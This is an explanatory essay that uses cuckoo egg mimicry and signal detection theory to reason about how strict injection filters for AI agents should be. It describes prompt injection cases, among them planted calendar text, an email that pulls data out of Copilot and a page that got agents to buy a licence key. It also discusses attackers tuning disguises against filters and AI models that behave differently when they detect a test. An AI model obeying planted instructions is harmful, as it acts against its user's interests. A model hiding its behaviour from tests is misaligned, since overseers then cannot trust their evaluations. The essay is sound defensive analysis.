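# What mimicry arms races in nature predict for filters that protect AI agents

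## Mimics, discriminating hosts and filters for AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a user's request by calling tools, for example to search an inbox, open a web page or read a file. The model chooses its next step based on the text they return. Strangers wrote much of that text, and a few of them put injections in it. An injection, short for indirect prompt injection, is text that someone places where an AI agent will read it, in order to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. One common defence is a filter, which is a classifier or model that screens text before the agent uses it and blocks what looks like an injection.

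Birds have faced the same kind of decision for far longer. A brood parasite is an animal that leaves its young in another's nest or colony, and the host is the animal tricked into raising them. Many hosts inspect their eggs and throw out the ones that look wrong, and many parasites lay eggs that resemble the host's. Biologists have run field experiments on this contest since the 1970s and have a theory of how strict a host should be. The theory may help people who run filters, who also have to judge items by appearance while someone else benefits from making harmful items look harmless.

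### How an injection reaches an agent

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The user states a task, the agent calls a tool, and the tool returns text, called the tool output. The agent adds this text to its context, the running record that the model reads before each step, and then decides what to do next. An attacker in this setting cannot alter the user's request, the agent or the filter. The attacker only needs to control a small part of what one tool returns, such as a product review, a table cell or the description of a calendar event.

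Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise Thursday's appointments. One is an invitation from outside the company, and its description says that lunch is at noon and that any assistant summarising the calendar should finish with a limerick. The calendar tool returns this description along with the other appointment details. If the agent follows the instruction, the user gets a summary and a harmless limerick, but the invitation could have contained an instruction to forward the user's inbox instead.

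*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes models' vulnerability to prompt injection to how they process text. A database engine treats commands and stored data differently, so a programmer can ensure that it never runs data as a command. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. In the post's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. On this account, prompt injection may never be fully preventable, though a filter can lower the risk.

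*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) lists several attacks on deployed products. In one, an attacker could extract a company's internal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email, even if the user never clicked on a link. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security firm Zscaler found on the open web. One used a fake documentation page for a Python library, with text hidden from human visitors that instructed coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested its own agent on the page with 26 language models, and the agent bought the key when running on four of them.

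The filter sits between the tool and the agent's context. It can't just look for commands, because ordinary correspondence is full of them. An email that asks its reader to bring a laptop to a meeting contains an instruction, but Kale and Vishwanath point out that it is not an injection, because it addresses a person and does not try to redirect the agent. A filter that flags imperative sentences will therefore raise many false alarms.

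Systems respond to alarms in different ways. In the system Liu studies, an alarm leads it to drop the tool output or stop the task and ask a human. In Claude Code, a coding agent, the text still reaches the agent, but with a warning to treat it as suspect and return to what the user wanted, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Other deployments use a fast first filter and send whatever it flags to a slower model, which takes roughly a second to check each item. The response determines how much harm a false alarm does.

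### The common cuckoo and its hosts

A female common cuckoo lays about eight eggs in a season, each in the nest of a smaller bird. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes what happens at each nest. The cuckoo comes in the late afternoon while the host is still in its laying period, removes one host egg, lays her own in its place and leaves, all in less than ten seconds. Her egg hatches first. When the chick is a few hours old, still naked and blind, it pushes the host's eggs and any chicks out of the nest, so a host that keeps the cuckoo's egg loses its whole brood. The host pair then feed the cuckoo chick for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves.

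Recognising and rejecting foreign eggs is probably the most effective defence hosts have against brood parasites, according to *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* (Ruiz-Raya and Soler, 2020). Most hosts seem to compare each egg with an internal template of their own eggs, though some pick out the odd one in the clutch.

Davies and a colleague tested one host, the reed warbler, by putting model cuckoo eggs in its nests. The warblers rejected poor copies more often than good ones. They also became more suspicious of good copies that appeared at dawn, or when a stuffed cuckoo sat on the nest, and they rejected every good copy that appeared before they had begun to lay. Real cuckoos lay eggs that resemble the warbler's, and they lay them quickly, in the afternoon, after the warbler has begun its clutch. It is unlikely to be a coincidence that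 these traits fit the warbler's defences so well. A mimic is an organism, or by extension a text, that is accepted because it resembles something acceptable. In the cuckoo's case, the resemblance includes timing as well as colour.

Two comparisons indicate that cuckoos and their hosts evolved in response to each other, which the fit between the cuckoo's tricks and the host's defences does not show by itself. First, common cuckoos come in strains that each favour one host species, and in Europe the strains whose hosts reject odd eggs lay reasonably good copies of the host's eggs. The dunnock does not reject odd eggs, and the cuckoos that use it lay pale brown, densely spotted eggs that show no sign of mimicking the colour of its plain turquoise ones. So mimicry appears where hosts discriminate. Second, birds that cuckoos cannot use, because they nest in holes or raise their chicks on seeds,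 show little or no rejection of strange eggs, so hosts seem to evolve discrimination in response to cuckoos.

These pressures form a cycle. At first, hosts accept any egg, and parasites' eggs don't mimic theirs. Parasitism favours hosts that reject strange eggs, which favours parasites with better mimicry, which in turn favours hosts that discriminate better. As this cycle would predict, *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* reports that the hosts of the best mimics are also the best at rejecting foreign eggs. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* explains that successful rejection depends both on how well the host discriminates and on how different the eggs are. A host can therefore also defend itself by changing the look of its own eggs so that the parasite's eggs no longer match.

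The cycle can end. Davies notes that hosts may do better to accept a copy once it is good enough and rejecting it is risky enough, and that a parasite may abandon a difficult host for a naive one.

### Two errors and a movable line

Signal detection theory, a general account of how to pick out a signal from noise, is the standard tool for deciding how strict a host should be. Ruiz-Raya and Soler apply it to eggs with a picture that works just as well for filters.

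A warbler can be modelled as scoring each egg by how far it departs from her template, and a filter gives each piece of text a suspicion score. In both cases, the scores of harmless and harmful items form two bell-shaped curves, with the harmful curve centred on a higher score. The curves overlap because some of a bird's own eggs are odd and some cuckoo eggs closely match them. The discriminator, whether bird or filter, cannot see which curve an item belongs to, so it rejects every item that scores above a cutoff called the acceptance threshold.

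Any line drawn in the overlap produces two kinds of error. A false rejection happens when a harmless item falls to the right of the line, as when the warbler throws out her own egg. Liu describes a case from a simulated bank, where a user asks an agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short confirmation that the password has changed. An open-source filter called PIGuard gives that message the highest possible score, so a system that drops flagged outputs fails the task even though nothing malicious occurred. The opposite error is to accept a harmful item that falls to the left, which leads to exploitation, such as a lost brood or a leaked inbox.

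The separation, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve. If both curves have the same width, the error rates for any line are easy to calculate from d′ and the line's position.

| Separation (d′) | Position of the line, in standard deviations above the harmless average | Harmless items rejected | Harmful items accepted |
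|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2 | 2% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 2 | 2% | 16% |

With the separation fixed at 2, moving the line to the right saves more harmless items but lets in more harmful ones, and moving it to the left does the reverse. Only a larger separation improves both columns, as the rows for 3 show. Mimicry pushes the curves together, which raises the risk of both errors. A good mimic therefore harms hosts even in nests it never visits, because wary hosts throw out some of their own eggs. According to Davies, when a reed warbler with a well-matched cuckoo egg in its nest rejects an egg, it removes the wrong one 30% of the time.

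Filters show the same trade-off. Liu ran PIGuard on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates an agent's work in banking, travel and office software. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught nearly three-quarters of the tool outputs that carried injections but also rejected a fifth of the harmless ones. With the threshold set to reject only 1% of harmless outputs, it caught 2% of the injected ones. Another filter, Horizon-Labs, caught 82% at the same 1%, which PIGuard could not have matched at any threshold.

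These figures also show that the bell-curve model is too simple. If PIGuard's scores formed two equal bell curves, its results at the default threshold would imply that it catches about a fifth of injections when it rejects 1% of harmless text. The measured share was a tenth of that, presumably because some harmless outputs, like the password message, score as high as any injection. The real distributions have lumps and long tails, so a filter's owner has to measure them.

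The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the base rate, the share of all encountered items that are harmful. Suppose the filter in the last row of the table, a respectable one, screens 10,000 tool outputs, of which 1% carry injections. It catches 84 of the 100 injections but also rejects about 225 of the 9,900 harmless outputs, so nearly three alarms in four are false. If only one output in a thousand carries an injection, there are about 27 false alarms for every real one. Kale and Vishwanath use the 1% figure in their cost estimates, and say that it is close to one estimate for job applicants' résumés but higher than estimates for web pages. The rarity of injections is therefore a reason to move the line to the right, though less far if accepting one could do great harm.

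Rarity has the same effect when parasitism is counted by the nest, as ornithologists do, rather than by the egg. Davies calculated that reed warblers should reject well-matched eggs only where cuckoos parasitise more than 19% of nests. The rate was 6% across Britain, and on a fenland study site it was 22% in one year and 9% in the next. The warblers accepted 97% of the well-matched model eggs, and this leniency may be about right for their risk of being parasitised.

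### What the comparison should predict

A useful comparison would help the owner of a filter decide where to set its threshold, given the base rate of attacks, how well the filter separates them from harmless text, and how much harm each kind of error does. It would also help predict how attackers will respond. Rejection by hosts changes what parasites do, and a new filter should likewise lead attackers to imitate harmless text more closely or to target agents with weaker filters. With both answers, one could judge when a defender can last, which depends on whether it can restore separation as fast as mimics erode it, without more false rejections than it can tolerate.

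Some of these predictions are better supported than others. The trade-off between accepting mimics and rejecting genuine items applies to any system that scores items against a threshold, including filters for AI agents. The predictions about attackers rest on an analogy and could fail, because cuckoo eggs change over generations through variation and selection, whereas a human attacker can study a filter and rewrite a text within hours. Some of the predictions have been tested on AI systems and others only in animals, and nobody seems to have tested the comparison as a whole.

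## Deciding which natural system a filter resembles

Many animals besides the cuckoo's host must tell acceptable items from harmful ones, and a rule that suits the host can be wrong for an animal in other circumstances. *Contrasting Theory with the Empirical Data of Species Recognition* (Ord, King and Young, 2011) compared threshold models with 92 experimental studies of how 111 species respond to their own and other species. It found no general predictor of when animals would discriminate, because that depended on what each species stood to gain or lose. The owner of a filter therefore has to decide which natural system it resembles before using that system to make predictions. The choice depends mainly on what the animal or filter knows about harmless items in advance, and on what it can do after rejecting an item.

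### Three discriminators and their deployments

A host that checks eggs knows what it is looking for. In *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, Yan, Wang and Liang (2025) put foreign eggs in 104 nests in north-eastern China, some empty, some with one host egg and some with several. A bird that picks out the odd egg in a clutch should do worst in an empty nest, where there are no other eggs for comparison. But in the empty nests, the warblers rejected all 12 plain budgerigar eggs and 10 of the 12 painted with spots. They did no better in nests with several host eggs, where they rejected 13 of 15 plain eggs and 10 of 15 spotted ones. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the birds carry a template in memory.

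The template seems to be loose. The warblers accepted all 30 eggs from other pairs of their own species, so they may recognize a reed warbler's egg without being able to tell which eggs are their own. Yan and colleagues also allow that the birds might accept a close match because throwing out one of their own eggs would be too great a loss.

An agent that reads only a company's own records is in a similar position to the warbler. The company has thousands of invoices and meeting notes that it believes are harmless, and a filter can learn what they look like. But a filter that has learned the company's style will probably pass anything written in that style, whoever wrote it. This prediction is an inference from the birds and has not been tested on AI systems.

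A template can also go wrong while the discriminator is learning it. Liebert and Starks (2004), in *The action component of recognition systems*, describe a paper wasp that takes over the colonies of a related species. The invading queen copies the hosts' odour. Her offspring have their own odour, but the host workers accept them anyway, probably because young workers learn the colony's smell on a nest that already holds both species. A filter trained on records that already contain planted injections could likewise learn to accept them.

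The colony guard is a second kind of discriminator. Honeybee guards stand at the entrance, compare each arrival's odour with a template of the colony's odour, and turn away those that differ too much. They don't need to recognise each nestmate individually, because all nestmates share the odour. An agent that reads email only from approved senders makes a similar check, using a verified address instead of an odour. It can also keep a separate record for each sender, as Richardson's ground squirrels do. Liebert and Starks report that these squirrels adjust their response to an alarm call according to how reliable that caller has been.

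This arrangement checks who sent a message but not what it contains, so an injection can get through when a trusted colleague forwards a stranger's email. Text from approved senders therefore needs some screening too, although the owner can reasonably expect fewer injections in it.

An agent on the open web has no pages of its own that its filter could learn to recognize, as a host bird learns to recognize its own eggs. Strangers write both the harmless and the harmful pages, and the harmless ones share no author or style that could serve as a template. The filter has to learn from examples of both kinds, much as a predator learns which prey to avoid. A general-purpose filter that has never seen a company's documents also resembles the predator, even when it screens that company's records.

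Predators face this problem in Batesian mimicry, where a harmless species escapes attack by looking like a harmful one. The scarlet kingsnake, for example, resembles the venomous coral snake. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) summarises a study in which predators attacked imperfect mimics less often where they were more likely to meet the dangerous snake. So the best response to the same appearance can depend on where it is found. Some web pages, such as security articles that quote an injection, are like the kingsnake in that they look dangerous but are harmless.

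Batesian mimicry describes the discriminator's position on the web well, but not the attacker's. A coral snake benefits when predators recognise it, whereas an injection's author wants it to pass for ordinary text. Biologists call this aggressive mimicry. Kloock (2000), in *Aggressive mimicry in the Pirate Spider, Mimetus notius (Aranae; Mimetidae)*, reviewed the literature and concluded that the theory of protective mimicry does not apply to aggressive mimicry.

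The pirate spider Kloock studied enters the webs of smaller spiders and eats them. Its movements resemble those of a small spider trying to take over the web, so the resident must decide whether to defend its web or flee. Kloock found that bouts of signalling averaged 3.6 seconds for harmless invaders and 2.1 for pirate spiders, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The averages are only about 0.9 standard deviations apart, so a filter that relied on this cue would perform poorly. Kloock then used local conditions, including how often residents met pirate spiders, to predict how cautious they would be at different sites. In staged encounters with pirate spiders, residents from sites with higher predicted caution were more cautious. For a web agent, then, the pirate spider is a better guide than the predator to what the attacker will do, though the predator is a guide to what information the filter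 can have.

| Natural system | What the discriminator knows in advance | Matching deployment | What it usually loses by a false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host checking eggs | What eggs like its own look like | Agent reading a company's own records | A record that the task needs |
| Colony guard | The odour that nestmates share | Agent with a list of approved senders | A message from someone it should hear from |
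| Predator judging strangers | Earlier encounters with both kinds | Agent on the open web | One page, often with substitutes |

### Guarding and searching

The last column of the table reflects a distinction that the biologist Kern Reeve drew in 1989. A guard judges whatever arrives and can accept many items or none. A searcher looks for something it needs and must spend more effort to find another candidate if it rejects one. Reeve worked out the best acceptance threshold for each case. The two thresholds can differ widely even when the items look exactly the same.

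Ord and colleagues set out both models as equations. Let *P* be the share of items that are harmless, *F* the value of accepting a harmless item and *f* the value of accepting a harmful one, which is negative if it does damage. At a threshold *t*, the discriminator accepts a fraction *G* of the harmless items and a fraction *B* of the harmful ones. If rejecting an item costs a guard nothing beyond the loss of that item, its average payoff per item is

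*W*(*t*) = *P F G*(*t*) + (1 − *P*) *f B*(*t*).

A searcher that settles for one item also pays a cost *C* for each candidate it inspects, and its payoff is

*W*(*t*) = [*P F G*(*t*) + (1 − *P*) *f B*(*t*) − *C*] / [*P G*(*t*) + (1 − *P*) *B*(*t*)].

The denominator is the share of candidates that the searcher accepts. If it accepts one in four, it inspects an average of four candidates for each one it accepts and incurs the search cost each time. The threshold that maximizes *W* gives a rule for each case. A guard should accept an item if its expected value is above zero, while a searcher should accept an item only if its expected value exceeds what the searcher can expect to get by moving on.

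Suppose, purely to illustrate the equations, that 1% of pages carry injections, that accepting a harmless page gains 1 point and accepting an injection loses 10, and that the two kinds of page have scores that follow equally wide bell curves with means 2 standard deviations apart. The best line for a guard then rejects about 2% of harmless pages and accepts 56% of injections. A searcher that loses 0.05 points for each page it fetches does best with a much stricter line, which rejects 20% of harmless pages and accepts 12% of injections, because it loses little by discarding a harmless page and fetching another. If each fetch loses 0.5 points, the best line moves most of the way back, rejecting 3% of harmless pages and accepting 44% of injections.

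When search is hard, it can be best not to discriminate at all. In the models that Ord and colleagues ran, once mates become hard enough to find, males do best to court every female they meet, including those of other species.

An agent can be a guard or a searcher. It is a guard when a user asks for a summary of Thursday's appointments, because no other calendar entry can replace one it rejects. A web agent that needs any page explaining how to install a program is a searcher, since it can open the next result. The same agent becomes a guard when the user gives it a particular page to read. A filter's owner could therefore use a stricter threshold for replaceable pages than for a document the user has named, though nobody seems to have tested this on AI agents.

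The evidence from animals is stronger for guards. Scharf and colleagues, including Reeve, reviewed 361 papers that cite the 1989 theory and found 45 that tested its predictions directly. About four in five agreed with the theory. More than three-quarters of the tests concerned the simplest guard model, and none concerned an animal that searches repeatedly, as many web agents do.

Repeated choices can reverse the usual advice to be more cautious when threats are more common. *Sequential choices using signal detection theory can reverse classical predictions* (McNamara and Trimmer, 2019) models an animal that must build up its reserves before it can breed. The animal gains a unit when it feeds and loses one when it runs from a possible predator, which it must later regain under the same danger. If predators are the only cause of death, the animal should run less readily as they become more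 common, because each escape adds to the risks it must take later. The reversal does not occur in the web-page example above, where raising the share of injections from 1% to 10% makes the searcher's best line stricter. But an agent that must make up for every blocked page by opening several more from the same risky source could be closer to the animal in this model.

Kloock's model covers the extreme case in which an animal cannot distinguish mimics at all from what they imitate. The animal's best policy is then to accept everything or reject everything. Rejecting everything is better when danger is common and deadly and the animal has other food. Accepting everything is better when safe opportunities are common and valuable, or when the animal is likely to die soon of something else. A web agent whose filter cannot detect the injections it faces has an equivalent choice about whether to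 open unknown pages at all.

### What the harmless party has at stake

The models so far treat harmless items as passive, but the people who write harmless text can also help or hinder a filter. Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, model recognition as a contest between a discriminator, a harmless party that benefits from being recognised, and a mimic that benefits from being confused with it. Each can put effort into its preferred outcome. The chance that the discriminator chooses correctly is the combined effort of the discriminator and the harmless party, divided by the total effort of all three.

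When all three find it worthwhile to invest, the chance of a correct choice settles at

harmless party's stake / (harmless party's stake + mimic's stake).

A party's stake is the difference between its payoff when it gets its way and its payoff when it doesn't. The discriminator chooses correctly 75% of the time if the harmless party's stake is three times the mimic's, and 25% of the time if it is a third of the mimic's. The discriminator's own stake doesn't affect these percentages. When more depends on its choice, it puts in more effort, but the harmless party then reduces its effort by the same amount.

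The three deployments also differ in how much the writers of harmless text will do to make it recognisable, which the threshold alone does not show. A company that wants its agent to trust its records controls both the records and the filter, so it has strong reason to make the records easy to recognise. A supplier that wants its invoices paid will probably make some effort to prove that they are genuine. Most people who write web pages gain little when a stranger's agent recognises their text as harmless, so they will do nothing to help it. In that case the simple formula no longer holds, and the contest is only between the filter's owner and the attacker.

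Some web authors may prefer to be mistaken for attackers. Kloock reasoned that a harmless animal should come to look less like a mimic if it benefits from being found, as a mate does, and more like one if being found harms it, as it does prey. Similarly, a shop that sells to agents benefits from being found by them, while a publisher that wants to keep agents out does not. All of this is inference from models of animals, but it implies that a filter's owner should expect more help from business partners than from the web at large.

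### What carries over and what does not

Most of the predictions depend on three features that the animal contests share with the contest over filters: harmless and harmful items have cues in common, both kinds of error do damage, and the opponent responds.

Filters and injections spread by copying rather than inheritance, so predictions that depend on inheritance do not carry over to them. According to *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host*, genes determine whether gray catbirds and American robins reject foreign eggs. A genetic defence spreads only as the birds that have it leave more young, which may be why some forest birds have no defence against cowbirds that have recently reached them. An owner can install a filter before the first attack, so the cycle need not begin with a defender that accepts everything. Attackers also need not specialise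 in one kind of victim, as the strains of cuckoo do. But copying strengthens the prediction that a successful disguise will spread, since attackers who have never met can use the same text.

Unlike cuckoos, attackers design their disguises, and they can test many versions against a copy of the filter and release only the one that passes. This makes it more likely that better filters will lead to better mimicry, but it also makes animal examples a less reliable guide to how long a filter will keep working.

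A third difference is that one operator can update many agents at once. A better way of recognising eggs takes generations to spread through a host population, but a company can give every agent a new filter on the same day. This makes it more plausible that a defender can restore lost separation. However, giving every agent the same filter removes a protection that hosts have. Birds of the same species differ in what they reject, so an egg that fools one pair may not fool another. A text that passes one copy of a filter will usually pass them all, so predictions that rely on variety among hosts are weaker for filters.

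Threshold theory also assumes that the item being judged cannot affect how it is judged, and this may be false in both settings. Scharf and colleagues describe parasitised wasp colonies that should have become stricter towards intruders but instead made more errors of both kinds, possibly because the parasite interferes with how the wasps discriminate. A filter built on a language model has a similar weakness because the text it screens can contain instructions addressed to the filter, and moving the threshold would not solve that problem.

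### Earlier biological analogies in computer security

Security researchers have borrowed from biology before, most ambitiously from the immune system. Liebert and Starks describe immunity as a threshold problem like egg rejection. A body that reacts too readily attacks its own cells, as in autoimmune disease, and one that reacts too little lets in pathogens, some of which carry molecules that resemble the body's own.

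In the 1990s the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and her colleagues built security tools on this idea, in a field that became known as computer immunology. Their 1994 method generated random patterns, discarded any that matched the data it was meant to protect, and used the rest to detect changes. Two years later they recorded the short sequences of requests that a program normally makes to its operating system and treated unfamiliar sequences as signs of an intrusion. This detected several known attacks without needing a description of each one in advance.

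In 2001 Jungwon Kim and Peter Bentley found that generating enough random detectors to cover real network traffic was impractical. They suggested using the technique only to weed out detectors that react to normal traffic. In 2002 David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed that an attacker could disguise an intrusion by padding it with harmless requests until the whole sequence looked normal, which they called a mimicry attack. Other researchers responded with monitors that also checked which part of the program had made each request, but in 2005 another group automated mimicry attacks that could evade those checks.

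This record supports a limited use of biology. The immune system inspired a workable design, learning what is normal and flagging the rest, but the resemblance did not make the design hold up against someone who studied it. The contest between people and software also followed the pattern of attack and reply that biologists describe in cuckoos and their hosts. Biologists have suggested such uses themselves. *Signal detection, acceptance thresholds and the evolution of animal recognition systems* (Suarez, Scharf and colleagues, 2020) proposes that threshold models could help in developing computer-based recognition for public security, though it reports no system that does this.

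*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) is about AI models that behave differently when they detect a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in the emissions laboratory. Ferrara compares these models to prey that evolve camouflage under pressure from predators. Training rewards whatever scores well in tests, so it can favour concealment even if the model has no intention to hide. Ferrara calls the analogy "structural-functional only" and does not claim that AI systems have biological fitness, mental states or a drive to survive.

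The roles differ for a filter, where an AI system does the inspecting and a person usually does the hiding. The same limit is still useful, because any prediction that depends on how birds breed needs separate evidence before we apply it to filters.

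## Setting the acceptance threshold

The guard equation gives the payoff for any threshold, and Reeve's 1989 model gives a rule for choosing one. Besides the filter's scores, the rule needs three numbers: how common injections are, how much harm a false rejection does and how much harm an exploitation does. With plausible numbers, the rule can lead a filter's owner to let nearly every injection through. Reed warblers treat cuckoo eggs in much the same way. Whether an owner should copy them depends largely on the harm from an exploitation, which is usually the hardest of the three numbers to estimate.

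### Deriving the rule

Let *p* be the base rate of injections. Let *R* be the harm to the user from rejecting a harmless text (a false rejection) rather than accepting it, and let *E* be the harm to the user from accepting an injection (an exploitation) rather than rejecting it.

In *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) calculate such losses for an animal that must feed until it is large enough to breed, and that dies if it feeds while a predator is near. Halfway to that size, its chance of eventually breeding is 0.904 if it feeds safely, 0.856 if it hides and zero if the predator catches it. Hiding when no predator is near therefore lowers that chance by about 0.05, while feeding when one is near lowers it by 0.856, more than 17 times as much.

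For a filter, *R* and *E* both depend on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm only attaches a warning to the text, as in Claude Code, a false rejection does little harm, so *R* is small. But an agent may obey an injection despite the warning, so rejecting the injection prevents less harm and *E* is smaller too.

Now suppose the line stands at some score *t*, and the owner considers moving it slightly to the left, so that the filter also rejects the texts in a thin slice just below *t*. Let *g* be the height of the harmless curve at that point and *b* the height of the harmful curve. For each item screened, the extra false rejections cost (1 − *p*) × *g* × *R*, multiplied by the width of the slice. The exploitations prevented save *p* × *b* × *E*, multiplied by the same width. The move is worthwhile if it saves more than it costs:

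*p b E* > (1 − *p*) *g R*.

Dividing both sides by *p g E* gives

*b* / *g* > (1 − *p*) *R* / (*p E*).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a score is among injections than among harmless texts. The filter should reject a text when this ratio exceeds the right side, *k*. The best threshold is the score where the two sides are equal. Setting the derivative of the guard equation to zero gives the same result.

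Only the ratio of *E* to *R* matters, so the owner can measure both in money, minutes or any other unit. Ord and colleagues say that in Reeve's models generally, the ratios between the parameters shape the thresholds, and the parameters' exact values are not especially important.

For two equally wide bell curves, the best line has a simple formula. Measured in standard deviations above the harmless average, it is

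*t* = *d′*/2 + ln(*k*)/*d′*.

The first term is the point halfway between the two peaks. The second moves the line right when *k* is above 1, which happens when injections are rare or do little damage, and left when *k* is below 1.

A single cutoff is the right rule only if the likelihood ratio keeps rising with the score. Suppose attackers all reuse one successful text, so the scores of injections cluster 2 standard deviations above the harmless average, with half the spread of harmless text. If *k* is 10, the rule rejects scores between about 1.8 and 3.5 and accepts anything higher, because texts with such extreme scores are too likely to be unusual but harmless. Attackers would soon find the gap above 3.5, so an owner would be unwise to leave it open for long. Even so, the best rule can include such a gap when the designer expects people to adapt. In *Classification in Equilibrium*, Penn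 and Patty (2025) model a designer who sets a rule knowing that people will respond by complying, cheating or abstaining. Under standard assumptions, they find that the best rules have either one cutoff or two.

### A worked example

Suppose one tool output in a thousand carries an injection, and missing an injection does 100 times as much harm as a false rejection. Then *k* is 0.999 / (0.001 × 100), or about 10, so the filter should reject a text only if its score is at least ten times as common among injections as among harmless texts. A text at this threshold has only about a 1% chance of being an injection, but the filter still rejects it because missing an injection would do so much more harm than a false rejection.

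With no filter, the one injection in every thousand items gets through and causes a loss of 100*R*. The table shows the best that filters with different separations can do.

| Separation (d′) | Best line, in standard deviations above the harmless average | Injections caught | Harmless text rejected | Expected cost per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 3.6% | 0.25% | 99*R* |
| 2 | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 72*R* |
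| 3 | 2.27 | 77% | 1.2% | 35*R* |
| 4 | 2.58 | 92% | 0.5% | 13*R* |

At a separation of 2, the best filter misses more than half of the injections. A line halfway between the peaks would catch 84% of them but also reject 16% of harmless texts. Its total is about 174*R*, much worse than having no filter.

At a separation of 1, the best filter catches fewer than 4% of injections and saves about 1*R* per thousand items. If screening a text is more than a thousandth as bad as a false rejection, the owner is better off switching the filter off. The filter still distinguishes injections from harmless text better than chance, but acting on its output is rarely worthwhile. An attacker who disguises injections well enough to cut the separation from 2 to 1 removes nearly all of the filter's value.

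If the threshold is fixed, better mimicry does not change how many harmless texts the filter rejects. If the owner keeps resetting the threshold to the best position, false rejections rise as mimicry improves, peak at 1.6% at a separation of about 2.1, and then fall as the threshold shifts to accept more texts. Few false rejections therefore don't prove that the filter is working well. It may separate harmful from harmless texts easily, or so badly that the best threshold lets almost everything through.

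When mimicry is good, the best filter accepts nearly everything only if accepting everything has a lower expected loss than rejecting everything. The expected loss per item is *pE* for accepting everything and (1 − *p*)*R* for rejecting everything, so in this example the two are equal when *E* is 999*R*. Above that point, the best filter rejects nearly everything. With *E* at 10,000*R* and a separation of 1, it rejects 96% of harmless text to stop 99.7% of injections. So when a filter separates injections from harmless text poorly, whether it should accept an item depends almost entirely on the losses and the base rate rather than on the item's score.

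These results follow from the model, and nobody seems to have tested whether owners who set their thresholds this way lose less than those who don't.

### Why reed warblers keep cuckoo eggs

In a calculation published in 1996, Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik found that reed warblers should reject well-matched eggs when the rate of parasitism is above 19%. The calculation compares a host that accepts every egg with one that tries to reject the cuckoo's, and counts each host's payoff in its own surviving eggs.

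A nest holds four warbler eggs, or three if a cuckoo has parasitised it. A pair that accepts every egg keeps all four of its own in an unparasitised nest and loses all three in a parasitised one.

A pair that tries to reject a well-matched cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg 30% of the time, so the cuckoo stays and the brood dies. The other 70% of the time, it removes the cuckoo's egg but cracks an average of half an egg of its own, which leaves 2.5. Across both outcomes, the pair saves an average of 0.7 × 2.5, or 1.75 eggs. In a nest without a cuckoo egg, Davies and colleagues assume that the same pair makes a mistake 30% of the time and loses 1.2 eggs when it does, which leaves an average of about 3.6.

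| What the pair does | Eggs surviving in a clean nest | Eggs surviving in a parasitised nest |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every egg | 4 | 0 |
| Tries to reject the cuckoo's egg | 3.6 | 1.75 |

A pair that tries to reject loses 0.4 eggs in a clean nest and gains 1.75 in a parasitised one. If *q* is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, rejecting is better when 1.75*q* is greater than 0.4(1 − *q*), so the critical rate is 19%. (Without rounding, the payoff in a clean nest is 3.64 eggs and the critical rate is 17%.) A cuckoo destroys the whole brood, but it can still be too rare to act on because rejection recovers less than half of what the pair would have had without one. Most British reed warblers face a risk below the critical rate, and they accept 81% of real cuckoo eggs.

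The conclusion depends heavily on the 30% error rate in clean nests, which is the assumed part of the calculation. If warblers made mistakes in only 5% of clean nests, trying to reject would lose them an average of 0.06 eggs per clean nest, and the critical rate would drop to about 3%. That is half the average rate of parasitism in Britain, so accepting would be a mistake for a typical pair.

Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, treats this error rate as unknown and asks how high it could be before accepting became the better choice. Lindholm assumes that hosts that try to reject remove only 19% of cuckoo eggs, the rate an earlier study measured at one English site, and break an average of 0.3 of their own eggs each time. In a clean nest, they lose one egg per mistake. When the threat is rare, a defence is worth having only if it makes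 almost no false rejections. If cuckoos parasitise 1% of nests, accepting everything is better once hosts make a mistake in more than 0.52% of clean nests, or about one in 190.

The same calculation works for filters. A filter is worth running only if its false rejection rate is below

*p* × (share of injections caught) × *E* / ((1 − *p*) × *R*).

With the numbers in the worked example, a filter that caught every injection would still do more harm than good if it rejected more than about 10% of harmless text. PIGuard rejected a fifth of harmless text at its default threshold in Liu's test, so it would do more harm than good however many injections it caught. The owner would have to raise its threshold, use a better filter or show that an exploitation does more than 100*R* of harm. The formula applies the warbler calculation to filters, and its result depends on accurate estimates of harm.

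Lindholm's fieldwork also suggests that hosts can accept eggs they recognise as foreign. At two British sites where cuckoos rarely or never parasitised reed warblers, some birds pecked hard at a model cuckoo egg, up to 100 times in half an hour, and then incubated it. Birds there that pecked at the egg were no more likely to reject it than to keep it. At Wicken Fen, where cuckoos were active, birds that pecked at an egg then rejected it.

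The model eggs were solid, so the birds may have failed to break them. Lindholm therefore painted one of the warblers' own eggs brown in each of several more nests. Birds at one of the unparasitised sites rejected these breakable eggs more often than they had rejected the models, and about as often as birds at Wicken Fen did. They could evidently recognise an odd egg, but put less effort into removing it where it was unlikely to be a cuckoo's.

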